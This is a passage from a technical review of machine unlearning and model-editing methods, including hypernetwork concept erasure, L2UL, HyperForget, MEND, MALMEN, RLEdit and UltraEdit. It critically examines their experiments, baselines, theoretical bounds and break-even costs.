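The choice of substitute also affects neighbouring concepts. When the engineers replaced the erased cat breeds with "cat", the suppression spread to every breed, so they used "animal" instead. Replacing a chain saw with an empty prompt distorted pictures of hand saws and power drills, while a suitable substitute left them intact. Somebody must therefore do the extra work of choosing a substitute and checking the neighbouring concepts for every item on a long list.

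A prompt that names both a forbidden and a permitted concept, such as a cat beside a dog, is another difficulty, because a single adapter acts on the whole picture. The UnHype experiments did not measure this. HyperErase offers a rough indication. Sun and colleagues generated an adapter for one object and used it when drawing nine others. The classifier recognised the object in 62.8% of the resulting images, compared with 70.6% for a version of the hypernetwork whose erasure had largely failed, so the adapter itself seems to have lowered recognition by about eight percentage points.

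### Concepts outside the training list

Wójcik and colleagues say the hypernetwork can produce adapters for "any arbitrary text concept", but they measured only whether erasing a concept also covers its synonyms. For "bird", they trained on "bird", "owl", "warbler" and "songbird". The test words, taken from MACE, were "avian", "fowl" and "winged creature", and recognition fell from 95.45% to 11.94%. For "ship", they trained on "ship", "frigate", "ocean liner" and "ferry", and tested on "vessel", "boat" and "watercraft". The results show that erasure generalizes to paraphrases, though the evidence comes from only six test words.

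The result for "airplane" does not show that the method generalizes to unseen terms, because the training list contained all three test synonyms, "jet", "plane" and "aircraft". The paper states that its training terms do not appear in the test set, but these do. The celebrity experiment also tested only names from the training list.

More importantly, the design conflicts with the claim. The retention loss trains the hypernetwork to output almost nothing for concepts that should stay. A hypernetwork trained to erase 100 celebrities and leave others alone can't also erase every celebrity whose name it receives, because its text input doesn't indicate which names the operator wants removed. If a 101st person asks for removal, the operator must add the name to the list and train again. Unlike MEND, the hypernetwork can therefore take edit requests only during training, and its input afterwards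 is an ordinary user's prompt. Sun and colleagues are more careful and limit their method to a family of concepts defined beforehand.

An editor for new removals would need two inputs, the concept to remove and the user's prompt. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) built a language model system with this structure, although it changes activations rather than weights. They trained a hypernetwork that takes an instruction, such as answering in C++ syntax, and the model's internal state on a user's prompt. The hypernetwork outputs a steering vector, a list of numbers that the operator adds to the model's activations to change its behaviour.

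They trained it on about 16,000 instructions and tested it on 500 that it had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 2, the steered Gemma-2-2b scored 0.608 on the new instructions, compared with 0.742 on instructions from its training. Putting the new instruction in the prompt instead scored 0.762. Each doubling of the number of training instructions raised the score on new instructions by roughly the same amount.

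These instructions mostly add something to the output, and removal may be harder. Still, the experiment suggests that a hypernetwork can handle new requests if it has trained on thousands of others. UnHype's lists had between four and 100 entries. A fair test of the broader claim would train a two-input version on some celebrities and then test whether it can erase others.

### Conditional suppression

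UnHype leaves the original weights intact and generates a new adapter for every prompt, so it suppresses a concept only while the operator runs the hypernetwork. Anyone who holds the weights can skip the hypernetwork and use the unmodified model, with no need for relearning. The low detection counts show how well the complete system suppresses nudity, but they don't show that the generator has lost the ability to draw it.

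One reason Lu and colleagues give for changing the weights themselves is that users with access to the source code can easily bypass filters and similar safeguards. Wójcik and colleagues make the same criticism of controls that act during generation, although it also applies to UnHype.

A company that wants to publish its weights could generate the adapter for "nudity" once and merge it permanently. But the merged adapter would act on every prompt, including harmless ones for which the hypernetwork would have output almost nothing. In Stable Diffusion it would also change the empty-prompt prediction, which UnHype leaves alone. For both reasons, the published results would no longer apply. To remove 100 celebrities, the company would also have to combine 100 adapters, and Lu and colleagues found that adapters interfere with one another when combined by a simple weighted sum.

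### No equivalent for language models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published hypernetwork that takes the name of a fact or concept and outputs an adapter that removes it from a language model. Several hypernetworks, including Doc-to-LoRA from Charakorn and colleagues, turn text into adapters, but *vSFT* (2026) lists their uses as adapting a model to new tasks and supplying it with documents, code repositories or skills. HyperSteer and FLAS, the two hypernetwork methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), take text as input but act on the model's activations.

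Some related systems are designed for safety. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) generates adapters that align a model with a chosen subset of safety policies rather than remove a named concept. In *HyperSafe* (2026), a hypernetwork takes activations from a fine-tuned model and outputs a small classifier that flags harmful prompts, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to UnHype's conditional suppression. Its method finds neurons that respond to the forget set, then trains small networks to shut them off only for inputs like those in the forget set. But engineers have to train these networks for each forget set, so the method can't work from a concept's name alone.

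UnHype's training method could probably carry over to language models, because it needs only a differentiable forgetting loss. Recognising the forbidden concept may be harder. A prompt for an image generator usually names what the picture should show, but a chatbot user can mention Anna Reyes in one message and ask "So where does she live?" several messages later. A hypernetwork that received only the latest message would lack the name it needs to generate a removal adapter.

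## Predicting the weights of a retrained model

Models retrained without the unwanted data are the strict standard for unlearning, but none of the editors described so far learns from them. An editor can learn from them by predicting the weights that retraining would produce. Researchers have tried this mainly on small networks, and most of their tests can't distinguish an editor that removes the data's influence from one that does nothing.

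### Pairs of models as training data

In *Learning to Unlearn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce an editor called Learning-to-UnLearn, or L2UL. It is meant for simple classifiers trained on very large datasets, where retraining is slow because of the data rather than the model. Each training example for the editor comes from a pair of classifiers:

1. Draw a random sample of 1,000 or 3,000 examples from the full dataset and train a classifier on it.
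2. Pick some of these examples as a forget set and train another classifier without them.
3. Store the original classifier's weights and a description of both datasets as the input, and the retrained classifier's weights as the correct output.

By default, L2UL repeats this 1,000 times, which takes 2,000 short training runs.

The editor needs a fixed number of inputs, but datasets vary in size and the order of their rows is meaningless. L2UL therefore describes a dataset by where its examples lie in the space of possible inputs. It picks four examples at random as landmarks and divides the space into four regions around them. It repeats this 100 times with different landmarks, which gives each example a list of 400 zeros and ones, with a single 1 per round marking the region it falls in. The dataset's vector is the average of these lists, so if 30% of the examples fall in a region, the entry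 for that region is 0.3.

A network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units, takes the vector of the full dataset, the vector of the forget set and the original weights. It outputs a complete set of new weights θ′. Training minimises the mean squared difference from the retrained weights θʳ, where n is the number of weights:

L = (1/n) Σ (θ′ᵢ − θʳᵢ)²

These vectors record proportions but not counts, a problem that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. Ten examples and a thousand examples with the same distribution have the same vector, although removing the thousand should move the weights about 100 times as far. The vectors also omit the size of the full dataset. L2UL learns from samples of a few thousand examples and then edits models trained on as many as 8.8 million, where each example has roughly 1/3,000 as much influence.

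### A bound that doing nothing also satisfies

For logistic regression, the simpler of their two main classifiers, Zhang and colleagues prove that

expected loss of the edited model ≤ expected loss of the retrained model + 2R√ε

where R is the length of the longest input vector and ε is the editor's squared error on new requests. The reasoning is that moving the weights a certain distance changes the loss by at most about R times that distance, so weights close to the retrained ones give a similar loss. A version for networks with several layers replaces 2R with a constant that grows with the product of the layer widths.

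The bound is useful only if ε is small, which isn't guaranteed when the editor has learned from small samples and is applied to a model trained on millions of examples. The proof also treats ε as the total squared error, whereas the training loss is an average over the weights. If ε is that average, the extra term should be √n times larger, or about 3,300 times for a network with 11 million weights.

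More importantly, the bound concerns accuracy, not forgetting. It applies to any weights near the retrained ones, including the original weights. After one example is deleted from a large dataset, a logistic regression model's original weights are usually very close to the retrained ones, so an editor that did nothing would satisfy a tight bound.

### Deleting one example out of millions

The main experiments have the same weakness. They use seven public tabular datasets, from Magic with 19,020 rows to HIGGS with 11 million. The base models are logistic regression and a small network with one hidden layer of ten units. In each of ten runs, L2UL removes one randomly chosen example, and Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy on test data. They compare L2UL with full retraining and three other methods. SISA splits the data into shards and retrains only the affected part, DeltaGrad approximates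 retraining from information saved during training, and FYEMU adds noise to the weights and then fine-tunes.

L2UL was about as accurate as retraining in every case except the small network on HIGGS. It handled a request on HIGGS about 400,000 times faster than retraining. That figure excludes preparation, although retraining the editor for HIGGS took only 5.2 seconds.

But removing one example out of 8.8 million hardly changes a classifier's accuracy, so the original model would match the retrained one almost perfectly. An editor can't do noticeably better in this test than leaving the weights alone, and it can easily do worse. The unedited model is not among the baselines. With the small network on HIGGS, L2UL's accuracy was between 60% and 65%, depending on the size of the samples it learned from. A retrained network classified 74% of the deleted examples correctly without having trained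 on them.

Zhang and colleagues test privacy on the small network, deleting 1,000 examples at a time. They use a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in the training data. They count the data as forgotten if the attack's score and the accuracy on the deleted examples are both lower than for the original and the retrained model. But their table omits the original model's scores, and if the goal is to match a retrained model, a score below the retrained model's is also an error. On HIGGS, L2UL classified only 63% of the deleted examples correctly, but it did about as badly on test data, so the network had got worse overall. On the Sepsis dataset, it assigned every example to the same class, and the attack could not be run.

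The criterion also marks SISA's result on HIGGS as incomplete forgetting. SISA retrains every affected part without the deleted examples, so this must be a false alarm.

The deletion of a single example is hard to detect even when the model has been retrained without it. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models for *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* and ran a membership attack on models retrained without one example. When they limited false alarms, the attack missed many of the deletions. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the deletion only after they gave it more of the model's internal activations. They also prove that telling n single deletions apart with linear scores requires at least on the order of log n independent measurements. One attack on a model's outputs therefore isn't enough to determine whether L2UL has removed an example.

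A test on artificial data is more convincing, because an editor that left the weights unchanged would fail it. Zhang and colleagues added wrongly labelled points to two classes that a straight line can separate, which lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 1 to about 0.5. When L2UL removed these points, accuracy returned to 1, so the editor can evidently make a large correction. However, the correct boundary is roughly the same every time, so an editor that always output the same weights could also pass.

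### The ResNet test

Zhang and colleagues also tried L2UL on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They used two scores from *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024). One is called ToW, for "tug of war":

ToW = (1 − d_forget) · (1 − d_retain) · (1 − d_test)

Each d is the difference in accuracy between the edited and the retrained model on one set of images, so a perfect match scores 1. L2UL scored 0.80, 1.00, 0.88 and 0.99 for 10, 100, 1,000 and 3,000 deleted images. The better of two baselines scored between 0.60 and 0.83. L2UL took about half a second per request, compared with 12 to 17 minutes for retraining.

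A do-nothing baseline is essential here too, because its score depends heavily on which images are deleted. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, an unedited ResNet-18 scored 0.988 for the 3,000 images it had memorised least and 0.231 for those it had memorised most. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they chose their images, and the only figure they give for the original model is its training time. If they chose the images at random, 0.99 would be a real achievement, because an unedited model recognises nearly all its training images, whereas a retrained model should recognise the deleted ones only about as often as test images. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, that was 84% of the time.

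The other score, which is less encouraging, is the gap between the edited and the retrained model in the share of deleted images that a membership attack classifies as unseen. A perfect match scores 0. L2UL's gaps were 0.30, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.14. They are identical to those of a baseline whose ToW had fallen to 0.01 for the two largest forget sets, so either the attack detects very little or the table contains an error. In two of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, an unedited model had gaps of 0.10 and 0.15. The settings differ, but L2UL's gaps look no better than these.

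Even a successful L2UL edit may leave a copy of the information in the editor, which learned from models trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that an example from HIGGS has a less than 0.4% chance of being drawn at least twice for the editor's training. But one draw is enough to pass on information, and by their formula the chance of at least one is about 9%. On the much smaller Magic dataset, the same settings would draw each example about 50 times, so the operator would have to retrain the editor after almost every deletion.

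### Generating a network with chosen losses

HyperForget, an earlier proof of concept, has a more serious version of this problem. In *Learning to Forget using Hypernetworks* (2024), Lara Rangel, Schoepf and colleagues trained its generators on millions of saved networks, many of which still recognise the classes to be forgotten. Anyone who has the generator can use it to produce such a network again. The team therefore considers the method unsuitable where privacy requires strict unlearning.

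HyperForget generates a network's weights with the noise-removal method used in image generators. A request gives a target loss for each class, high for the classes to forget and low for the others. The first of two versions, DiHyFo-1, generates new weights from the network's current weights, its current losses and the target losses. It extends G.pt, a system from *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (2022) that updates a network's weights to reach a requested loss. In training, DiHyFo-1 receives an earlier and a later snapshot from the same training run, with noise added to the later one, and learns to recover the later weights. Some of these runs drop a few classes partway through, which gives the generator examples of rising losses.

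DiHyFo-2 takes only the target losses. It therefore doesn't edit a base model but generates a new network with the requested strengths and weaknesses.

The generated networks are tiny classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The largest has seven hidden units and about 5,600 weights. The generator has 12 transformer layers of width 1,536, or roughly 340 million weights, which is about 60,000 for each weight it predicts. Its training data consisted of 3.7 million snapshots, saved at 200 per training run, which implies about 18,500 runs. To keep the task manageable, Lara Rangel and colleagues saved only snapshots that recognised the digits 5 to 9 well, so the generator could make networks forget only digits from 0 to 4.

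| Digits to forget | Accuracy on the other digits: DiHyFo-1 (%) | DiHyFo-2 (%) | Retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.7 | 73.7 | 91.9 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 95.0 |

All these networks, including the retrained ones, had zero accuracy on the forgotten digits. Zero accuracy is the right target when forgetting a whole class, because a network that never trained on the label "2" has not learned to output it. But suppression can easily achieve the same score, since lowering a single output bias far enough stops a network from ever outputting "2".

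On membership attacks, the generated networks scored close to the retrained ones, except for DiHyFo-1 on a simpler version with four digits, where it scored 0.63 and 0.65 and the retrained networks scored 0.42 and 0.34. Lara Rangel and colleagues generated several networks per request and kept those with the best test accuracy, which makes the results look better. Individual networks varied a lot. In one sample of 24 from DiHyFo-2, the agreement between requested and actual losses ranged from 0.96 to −10.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

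Such generators may not even produce new networks. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared G.pt's output with the saved networks it was trained on and found near copies. Adding random noise to a saved network gave results that were just as accurate and novel. They did not test HyperForget, but if it behaves like G.pt, it mostly retrieves a saved network with the right combination of losses and uses a lot of computation to do so.

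### Learning to edit from a reward

L2UL and HyperForget both need many trained networks as examples. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (Malik, 2026) avoids this by making the editor a reinforcement learning agent. The agent tries an action, receives a reward (a number that measures the result) and gradually learns which actions bring high rewards. It takes the weights of one layer as input, and its action is a change to those weights, which it chooses without needing the base model's gradient.

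Malik built two environments. In MaskWorld the agent multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1, and in ShiftWorld it adds a number between −0.05 and 0.05. For larger layers, the agent outputs its change in low-rank form. The reward is

R = α · utility + β · objective

In the unlearning experiment, an MNIST classifier had to forget the digit 7. The reward combined utility, which was accuracy on the other digits, with weight α = 3, and the objective, which was accuracy on 7, with weight β = −2. Before the edit, accuracy was 92.84% on the other digits and 89.55% on 7, for a reward of 0.99. After the MaskWorld edit, the accuracies were 93.51% and 0%, for a reward of 2.81. ShiftWorld did almost as well, with 93.50% and 0.06%.

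Accuracy on the other digits probably rose because the network could no longer mistake them for a 7. The edit changed only one layer of 4,096 weights near the output. The earlier layers presumably still detect the shape of a 7, so a little relearning might restore the network's ability to recognize it. Malik doesn't test this or compare the edited network with a retrained one.

The bias experiment used a toxic-comment classifier that had learned to treat words such as "black" as signs of toxicity. The agent edited only the 32 weights of the final layer. Accuracy on a test set designed to expose the bias rose from 55.36% to 61.80% with MaskWorld and 62.52% with ShiftWorld, while accuracy on ordinary comments fell by about one point or less. Fine-tuning the same layer left accuracy on the bias test at 55.52%. However, the agent's reward came from examples of the same kind as the bias test,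 and it is unclear whether fine-tuning used any such examples.

In these experiments the agent makes a single change to one network for one purpose. This is closer to optimising each request by trial and error than to training a reusable editor, since forgetting the digit 3 would require a new reward and new training. ShiftWorld was also sensitive to its settings. In separate tests, allowing two changes instead of one lowered accuracy on the other digits from 92.85% to 80.06%, and raising α from 3 to 10 left accuracy on 7 at 81.19%.

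A reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so an engineer could reward an edit for withstanding a membership attack or a round of relearning, which is harder to express as an ordinary loss. But a reward provides only one number per attempt, rather than one for every weight as a gradient does. Malik considers editing all layers of a network infeasible for now because the number of possible actions makes training unstable. RLEdit, covered in the next section, applies reinforcement learning to long sequences of edits in language models.

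### Billions of weights

Predicting all the weights of a language model is much harder than predicting those of a digit classifier, partly because there are far more of them. L2UL's network has 256 units in its first hidden layer and 64 in its last, so it needs 320 weights of its own for every weight of the base model. For ResNet-18 that comes to about 3.5 billion, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain whether they used the network at this size. For a model with 7 billion weights it would be 2.2 trillion. MEND avoids the problem because a fine-tuning gradient splits into two vectors per token, but the difference between an original and a retrained model generally has no such simple form.

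Retrained examples also take a long time to produce. One retraining of ResNet-18 took up to 17 minutes. Making 1,000 pairs by training on the full data each time would take about 23 days, and the editor would save time only after about 2,000 requests. L2UL trains on small samples instead, but its results on HIGGS suggest that this makes the predictions worse. An operator with enough compute to train a large language model thousands of times would have little need for an editor. The examples would take less compute if the editor only had to predict adapters fine-tuned with and without certain data, but it could then remove only what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

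Even with unlimited computing power, a retrained model doesn't have one correct set of weights. Suppose a network has two hidden units and computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

Its input weights and output weights are both (1, −1). Swapping the two hidden units changes both lists to (−1, 1) but leaves the function unchanged. If both versions occur equally often as correct answers for the same input, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, a network whose weights are all zero and which outputs 0 for every x. This is an extreme form of the averaging problem that weakened the adapters in HyperErase.

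The units in a layer of ten can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes, and for a layer of 4,096 units the number of orderings has about 13,000 digits. Networks retrained from different random starts also differ in more than the order of their units. Engineers can reduce the problem by starting both models in a pair from the same initial weights, and an editor that receives the original weights can learn to keep their order. A diffusion model can output one of the possible answers instead of their average. HyperForget also adds reordered copies of networks to its training data, but this may not be enough. Zeng and colleagues found that another weight generator, which produces networks representing 3D shapes, stopped generating recognisable shapes when even one reordered copy of each network was added to its training data.

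Predicting the retrained model's outputs instead of its weights avoids both the huge number of values to predict and the equivalent arrangements of weights. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) estimates how each training example affects the model's outputs, uses this to predict what a retrained model would output, and then fine-tunes the original model to match. This is gradient-based unlearning, but the predicted outputs could also serve as training targets for an editor like MEND, which would then learn to imitate retraining without reproducing any particular set of weights.

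## Serving many requests: batches, sequences and cost

A company that removes one address will probably have to remove many more, but MEND's edits interfere with one another as their number grows. MALMEN reduces the interference within a batch by solving a least-squares problem, and RLEdit trains the editor on long sequences of edits. UltraEdit has no trained editor, yet it usually inserts facts as well as these methods or better, so it is unclear how much the trained network contributes. All the experiments in this section replace or add facts rather than remove them.

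### Combining a batch of edits

MEND computes a weight change for each token of each request and adds the changes together. Each change also affects the output for every other input that overlaps with its own. For example, suppose a layer has a single output, and two requests have the inputs u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The first request should raise its output by 1, and the second should lower its output by 1. Applied separately, the weight changes (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6) do this. Their sum, (0.2, −0.6), raises the first output by only 0.2 and lowers the second by only 0.2.

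Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, call this a cancellation effect. Their editor, MALMEN, keeps MEND's network but combines its outputs differently. If the network proposes the change S_j for token j, that change alone would shift the layer's output by d_j = S_j u_j. MALMEN looks for one change S that reproduces all these shifts as closely as possible:

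minimise ‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖²

The columns of U are the inputs, the columns of D are the wanted shifts, and λ is a learned constant that keeps S small. The solution is

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

In the example, a λ near zero gives S = (1, −3), which moves the outputs by +1 and −1 as intended, but this change is five times as long as the simple sum, so it disturbs other inputs more. With λ = 0.1, S shrinks to (0.67, −2), and each output moves by two thirds of the intended amount.

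When Tan and colleagues applied 512 edits at once to GPT-2, 99.7% succeeded with the least-squares step and 52.2% with simple addition. On GPT-J, MALMEN could edit over a hundred times as many facts as MEND with similar performance. After 8,192 edits, the model correctly answered 99.7% of the edited questions and 92.8% of the reworded ones. Mistakes often affected only part of an answer. In one edited model, the answer to an unrelated question changed from "New York City" to "San York City". If a removal failed in this way, most of an address might remain intact.

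MALMEN also needs much less memory in training. MEND backpropagates its loss through the language model and into the editor in one pass, so it has to store the editor's intermediate results for every token in the batch. MALMEN splits the pass in two. It first backpropagates only as far as the edited weight matrix, where the gradient has the same size however large the batch is. It then converts this into a gradient for the wanted shifts,

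∇_D L = ∇_W L · (UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹U

and reruns the editor on a few tokens at a time to finish the job. The result is identical, but thousands of edits now fit on one graphics processor.

### Editing a model that has already changed

Batches help only if requests can wait. If requests arrive over several months, each later batch is applied to a model that earlier batches have altered, but the editor was trained on the original model's gradients. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 8,000 facts in 400 successive batches. The table shows the percentage of edited questions answered correctly after the last batch. The times include training the editor or, for the direct method AlphaEdit, preparing its matrices.

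| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| MEND, retrained along the way | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 5.93 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 | 46.6 | 0.0 | 2.28 |
| MALMEN, retrained along the way | 12.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 9.43 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 6.18 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 | 84.4 | 71.1 | 0.22 |

Retraining MEND and MALMEN during the sequence of edits helped very little, so an outdated editor can't be the whole problem. Their losses still covered only the current edits, so training did not penalize damage to earlier ones.

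RLEdit, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains on whole sequences. At each step the editor changes the model, and the next request meets the changed version. The reward for step t is

r_t = −(L_t + Σ μ^(t−i) L_i + η‖ΔW_t‖²)

where L_t is MEND's usual loss for the current request. The sum covers the previous k requests, and μ gives older ones less weight. The last term penalises large weight changes. RLEdit adds up the rewards over the sequence and only then updates the editor.

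Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the model's weights as the state and each edit as an action. Every part of the reward is differentiable, so RLEdit trains its editor by ordinary backpropagation, whereas Malik's agent learns by trial and error. In effect, RLEdit extends MEND's training from one edit to a sequence. Over 2,000 edits, the same training improved MEND by 23% and MALMEN by 52% on average.

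*HiEdit* adds a second network that chooses which layers to change for each request. This network reads the vectors u and δ from every candidate layer, scores the layers and activates the editor only for those with the highest scores. Its reward is

r_layers = r(chosen layers) − r(all layers)

which is positive only if editing fewer layers worked better than editing all of them. The number of layers is fixed, so the network learns which layers to edit but not how many. HiEdit performed 8.48% better than RLEdit on average while changing half as many layers per edit. One possible weakness is that its locality term compares each model with the one just before it, whereas RLEdit compares it with the original. Thousands of small shifts could therefore add up without ever incurring a large loss.

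*TamEdit* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also trains its editor over sequences, but computes the loss on the final model. During training, a memory collects every request made so far, along with rewordings and questions about neighbouring facts, and the loss at the end of the sequence covers all of them. The editor generates a low-rank change from the model's internal representation of the request. A few gradient steps also adapt the editor itself to each new batch, so TamEdit still does some optimisation per request.

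In the 8,000-edit test, TamEdit was about as accurate as RLEdit on edited questions and took 0.55 seconds per edit. On unrelated questions from the same dataset, it scored 51.4% against RLEdit's 44.8% with Llama-3-8B, and 35.3% against 27.4% with Mistral-7B. Tian and colleagues trained TamEdit on CounterFact and tested it on other datasets, so this advantage doesn't depend on training with questions from the test datasets. In a shorter test, leaving neighbouring facts out of the memory lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 53.0% to 37.7%, and on edited questions from 88.1% to 56.3%.

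### Editing without a trained network

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, remove the editor network and keep most of what surrounds it. UltraEdit collects the input and the output gradient at each edited layer, then standardises both with a running mean and standard deviation that it updates after every batch. If ũ and δ̃ are the standardised vectors, the wanted shift is

d = −α‖ũ‖² δ̃

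and a least-squares step like MALMEN's combines the shifts into one weight change. Nothing needs training beforehand.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares UltraEdit with RLEdit and with their own refinement, StableEdit. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers to edited and unrelated questions after 20,000 edits on the question-answering dataset ZsRE.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J |
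|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 44.5 / 48.1 | 36.8 / 38.9 | 27.2 / 27.3 |
| RLEdit | 71.6 / 30.7 | 91.1 / 41.4 | 72.7 / 21.8 |
| UltraEdit | 85.3 / 47.4 | 90.1 / 49.5 | 78.0 / 27.1 |
| StableEdit | 87.4 / 50.3 | 90.6 / 48.2 | 82.1 / 31.5 |

RLEdit leads slightly on the edited questions for Llama-3-8B and trails everywhere else. Gu and colleagues also ran UltraEdit for 2 million edits, after which Llama-3-8B still answered 83.5% of the edited questions correctly.

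However, the comparison depends on the settings. Gu and colleagues measured 14.3% for RLEdit with GPT-J on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, while Ma and colleagues measured 97.3%, almost the same as UltraEdit's score.

The scores on unrelated questions are also a poor measure of locality, because they count correct answers rather than unchanged ones. On FEVER, Llama-3-8B gave the expected answer to 0.26% of unrelated claims before editing and 67.1% after UltraEdit's 20,000 edits. A perfectly local method would have left the figure at 0.26%. The edits probably taught the model the dataset's answer format, which it then applied to every question of that type.

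Ma and colleagues attribute the stability of these methods to the running normalisation. Subtracting the mean gradient removes the push that all edits share, and dividing by the spread stops a few directions from dominating. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the weight changes then stay bounded and the changes for unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular on average, so they interfere less. The proof still holds if the gradients first pass through a small network like RLEdit's. The theory also fits the surprising result that later edits worked better when the model had already received earlier ones, since earlier edits give the method more data from which to estimate the mean and spread.

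One assumption is that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it proves that the weight changes are bounded but not that they shrink. Ma and colleagues support the assumption by showing that their running estimates stabilize. But this is weak evidence, because an average over a growing number of samples moves less with each new batch anyway.

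The ablations are also less conclusive than they look. Without normalisation, UltraEdit's average accuracy on edited questions fell from 84.5% to 36.2%, but 36.2% is also the average for the three unedited models. The edits had barely changed the models rather than damaging them, probably because the step size was far too small for raw gradients. Similarly, StableEdit without normalisation scored 39.13% on a test where the unedited model scored 39.14%. Freezing the running statistics is a more informative test. It reduced accuracy to 1.1%, far below that of the unedited models, so updating the statistics does seem essential.

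### What the trained network still contributes

UltraEdit is nearly the same as MALMEN with an untrained editor. Before training, MEND's network, which MALMEN uses, returns the standardised vectors unchanged. MALMEN's wanted shift is then −α(ũ · u)δ̃, which differs from UltraEdit's only in using ũ · u instead of ‖ũ‖². Gu and colleagues also tried this variant, which reached 74.3% on edited questions, compared with 84.5% for the standard version. For inserting facts, normalisation and least squares therefore seem to account for most of the performance, even without training.

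A trained network can still learn from examples outside the request. UltraEdit receives the gradient for one answer and cannot learn which neighbouring facts should stay the same or which implied facts should change. PropMEND's gains came from training on implied facts, and TamEdit's ablation suggests that training on neighbours also helps. TamEdit's experiments did not include UltraEdit, so it isn't known whether this training would be enough to beat UltraEdit.

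### The break-even point

An editor saves time overall once the number of requests exceeds

training time ÷ (time per request with the alternative − time per request with the editor)

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives times for 10,000 edits on GPT-J: 98.25 seconds for MEND, 1,716 seconds for fine-tuning, 7.44 hours for MEMIT and 12.29 hours for ROME. MEND is therefore about 4.4 seconds faster per edit than ROME. The researchers used an existing MEND editor and don't report its training time. Mitchell and colleagues trained editors for larger models in less than a day, so the table uses a full day as an upper limit.

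| Editor | Training time | Alternative | Saving per request | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 24 hours at most | ROME | 4.4 s | 19,600 requests |
| MEND | 24 hours at most | MEMIT | 2.7 s | 32,400 requests |
| MEND | 24 hours at most | Fine-tuning | 0.16 s | 534,000 requests |
| MALMEN | 12.25 hours at most | MEMIT | 7.4 s at most | 5,900 requests |
| RLEdit | About 5 minutes | AlphaEdit | 6.1 s | 50 requests |
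| RLEdit | About 5 minutes | UltraEdit | None | Never |

The MEND rows show only speed, which is misleading at this scale. In the same study, GPT-J answered 26.4% of a set of questions correctly before editing. After 10,000 edits, it answered 19.4% correctly with MEND, 21.0% with ROME and 96.7% with MEMIT, which was slower than MEND.

MALMEN is a better test because its edits worked. Tan and colleagues took 12.25 hours to train it and edit 16,384 facts on GPT-J, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours. If all 12.25 hours count as training, MALMEN breaks even after at most 5,900 requests. But their MEMIT runs took 7.4 seconds per fact, compared with 2.7 seconds in the original study. At the faster speed, MALMEN might not break even until about 16,500 requests. MEMIT could be faster still, since 6.54 of the 7.44 hours in the original study were spent on calculations that ran one at a time but could run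 in parallel.

RLEdit's training takes an estimated 290 seconds or so, based on the 0.145 seconds per edit that Li and colleagues report in a test with 2,000 edits. The estimate assumes that their figure includes the training time, spread over those edits. With training included, RLEdit's total time soon falls below AlphaEdit's as the number of edits grows. It never falls below UltraEdit's, because UltraEdit takes 0.07 seconds per edit and needs no training. A trained editor is therefore worth using over UltraEdit only if its edits are better.

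Each new base model needs a new editor, so the count of requests also starts again whenever the company replaces its model. If a company receives a few hundred removal requests per model, the time saved by faster edits would not by itself make up for a day spent training the editor.

### Repeated removal requests

The least-squares step and training over sequences don't depend on what an edit is for, so engineers could use both for removal. But a success rate that is acceptable for editing facts might be too low for removal. After 8,000 edits, RLEdit's best model got 10.6% of the edited questions wrong. If an editor failed at that rate when removing 8,000 people's addresses, the model could still disclose about 850 of them.

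Removal requests also resemble one another more than ordinary edits do, because many have the same target, such as "I don't know". Suppose the input for each address question has a part shared by all address questions and a part specific to the person, that these parts are equally long and perpendicular, and that n requests each ask for the same shift towards a refusal. Adding the edits together gives each edited question (n + 1)/2 times the intended shift, or five times as much after nine requests. Least squares with a small λ corrects this, but it also gives questions about people who never made a request n/(n + 1) of the shift, which is half after one request and 90% after nine. After enough removals, the model might refuse to give any address, even a public one such as the city library's.

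Running normalisation could cause the opposite problem. If every request pushes the model towards the same refusal, much of that push ends up in the mean gradient, which the method subtracts. The remaining gradient is mostly specific to each address, so the model might become less likely to give the address without becoming more likely to refuse. UltraEdit has no component that could restore the missing push, but a trained editor can add a constant push back through its learned offsets, and can learn when not to from a loss that includes other people's addresses. This may be the strongest reason to keep a trained network for removal, although apparently no experiment has tested it.

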